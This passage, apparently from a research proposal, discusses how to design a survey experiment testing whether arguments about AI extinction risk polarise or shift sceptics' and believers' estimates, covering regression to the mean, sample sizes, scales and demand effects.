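The correlation measures how closely people's second answers follow their first, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose the average estimate is 24%, as in the AI Impacts survey, and the correlation is 0.8. Sceptics who first said 5% will average 24 + 0.8 × (5 − 24), or 8.8%, the second time. Believers who first said 60% will average 52.8%.

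Suppose a debate does harden views, leaving sceptics 3 points lower and believers 3 points higher than they would have been without it.

| | Sceptics | Believers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Second survey, after an unrelated text | 8.8% | 52.8% | 44 points |
| Second survey, after the debate | 5.8% | 55.8% | 50 points |

A researcher who surveyed only the debate audience would see the gap shrink from 55 points to 50 and report convergence. But the debate left the gap 6 points wider than the unrelated text did. The Harvard survey had no such control group, so the same drift could have hidden some hardening there.

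Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, show that regression to the mean can look like social influence. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, and told them that other students' average ratings were on the screen but invisible. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the group's, although they had never seen the group's ratings and so could not have been influenced by them. The computer had tended to assign lower group ratings to faces that a student had rated highly, and the ratings of those faces were likely to fall anyway. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen took the first rating into account.

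A control group undergoes the same drift, so the researchers don't need to know its size in advance. Calculating the drift and subtracting it would be less reliable, because the formula gives only a rough estimate. Extinction estimates are lopsided, with many low answers and a few very high ones, and the correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. If the correlation were 0.5, the sceptics would drift to 14.5% and the believers to 42%, halving the gap between them.

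### How many people it would take

To find out whether an argument affects the two camps differently, researchers have to compare four averages: sceptics who read it, sceptics who did not, believers who read it and believers who did not. Each of these groups is a cell. The number of people needed in each cell is

n = 4 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference between the two effects the study should be able to detect. The 4 reflects the combined chance error in all four averages. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a true difference of size δ four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 4 × 625 × 7.85 ÷ 9, or about 2,180 people per cell.

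The first survey reduces the number of participants required. Much of the variation in people's later answers comes from differences that existed before the experiment, and the researchers can remove it by adjusting for each person's first answer. This multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two answers. If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36 and the required number falls to about 785. If opinions are less stable and r is 0.5, it is about 1,635, roughly twice as many.

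Five conditions and two camps make ten cells of about 785 people each, or 7,850 in total. If a quarter of them failed to answer the last survey, the researchers would need to start with about 10,500, and they would have to screen more people than that to find enough sceptics and believers. The study would be large but realistic. Within each camp, the groups that read the two arguments in opposite orders would be big enough to detect a difference of roughly 2 points.

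A study with only 49 people per cell, a sixteenth of 785, would have about a 10% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) works through a case with this much power, in which statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect more than threefold on average. The statistics blog Data Colada warns against a related mistake, concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. If an argument moved believers by 3 points and sceptics by 2, and only the first shift reached significance, that would not be evidence of hardening.

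Even 785 people per cell may be too few. That sample could detect a difference of 3 points between the camps, but the arguments in the main AI Impacts survey raised estimates by only about 1.3 points on average. Detecting a difference of 1.3 points would take about 4,180 people per cell. Longer and better arguments might have large enough effects for the smaller sample to suffice.

Failing to find a difference would not be enough to establish parallel updating, because the researchers would have to show that any difference is small. With 785 people per cell, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way, so a result of exactly zero would rule out differences larger than that, but not modest hardening.

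### Does asking first change the result?

People who have already given an estimate may change it less than they otherwise would, because they want to appear consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign of this in six studies. But Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested it on 13,163 Americans and found that asking for people's views beforehand shrank effects by about 20% on average. In an experiment that told people where the parties stood on importing prescription drugs, the effect shrank by 25% to 56%, depending on the sample.

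If a true difference of 3 points shrank by 20%, the researchers would see only 2.4 points and would need about 1,230 people per cell to detect it, still far fewer than the 2,180 they would need without adjusting for a first answer. Jordan and colleagues recommend asking for a first answer in most studies for the same reason. The proposed experiment needs one anyway to identify the sceptics and believers. Putting a week between the surveys might help people forget what they said, although adding more questions between the two measurements within a single survey did not reduce the shrinkage.

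### Percentage points or odds

Researchers can get opposite results from the same answers, depending on the scale they use. Suppose that, compared with the control group, an extinction argument raises sceptics' estimates of the risk from 5% to 7% and believers' from 60% to 65%. The gap between the camps grows by 3 percentage points. But the sceptics' odds rise by 43% and the believers' by only 24%, so the camps move closer together on a log-odds scale. Statisticians usually use this scale, on which multiplying the odds by a given number always counts as the same distance.

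Log odds suit the question of whether both camps gave an argument the same weight, because under Bayes' rule an argument with the same weight shifts both camps' log odds by the same amount. They also reduce the floor effect, in which low answers have little room to fall. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. Someone who starts at 1% can drop by only one percentage point, so if change were measured in percentage points, nearly all the hardening would have to come from believers.

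But log odds exaggerate tiny differences near zero, and an answer of exactly 0% has no log odds at all, so researchers have to replace it with a small number. If they use 0.1%, a sceptic who goes from 1% to 0% moves about ten times as far as a believer who goes from 60% to 65%. If they use 0.01%, the sceptic moves about twenty times as far. A few people who round down to 0% could decide the result, so researchers should choose the replacement before collecting any data and report both scales. If sceptics' estimates fall and believers' estimates rise, both scales will usually show hardening. If both camps move the same way and the gap widens on only one scale, the result is better described as unequal persuasion than as hardening.

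Measures of certainty can reveal hardening that the estimate doesn't show, but people who already score near the top of the scale have little room to rise, as in Velez and Liu's first experiment. The researchers should therefore also ask what people would do or give up for their view.

### Wording and answer format

The answer format can affect people's estimates more than any argument. In a public survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute got a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When it instead asked people from the same sample for a "1 in X" chance, and gave them examples of very unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million. The same person might therefore count as a believer or a sceptic depending on the format. All three surveys should use the same one, preferably a box that accepts decimals,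 which avoids the problems with sliders and ranges in the AI Impacts and Harvard surveys.

The question should not mention a party, even for people who read the party labels, because a label in the question could make people express loyalty in their answer without changing their estimate. In *An Unclear Gap* (Roush and Sood, 2026), Americans rated identical small falls in unemployment and inflation about 5 to 10 points less favourably on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the opposing party.

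The researchers also should not ask people how far an argument changed their minds, as Lord and colleagues did in 1979. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) argue that people often answer such questions by giving their current opinion instead of how it has changed. In 2017, for example, a pollster asked voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore had made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Many of those voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway.

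### If participants guess the purpose

People who give an estimate, read a warning and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researchers are studying. If they try to be helpful, both sceptics and believers will raise their answers after the warning and lower them after the rebuttal, which would look like parallel updating. This risk is smaller for people who read both arguments, because they can't easily tell which answer the researchers want.

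Participants may be less inclined to give the answers researchers want than this suggests. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five kinds of experiment with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently change them. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests another explanation, that people may not have read carefully enough to know which answers were wanted. Inattention would also weaken the effect of the arguments in an AI experiment and make every position look more like "no change". The researchers could screen for inattention before anyone reads an argument, since screening afterwards could remove different kinds of people from different conditions.

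The researchers could also measure how much participants change their answers to please them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) encourage participants to answer in a particular direction and estimate how much this pressure could affect results. Here, two extra groups could read the unrelated text. The researchers would tell one group that they expect higher estimates and the other that they expect lower ones. If the two groups' answers differed by only half a point, a wish to please could not explain a 3-point rise in both camps after the extinction argument.
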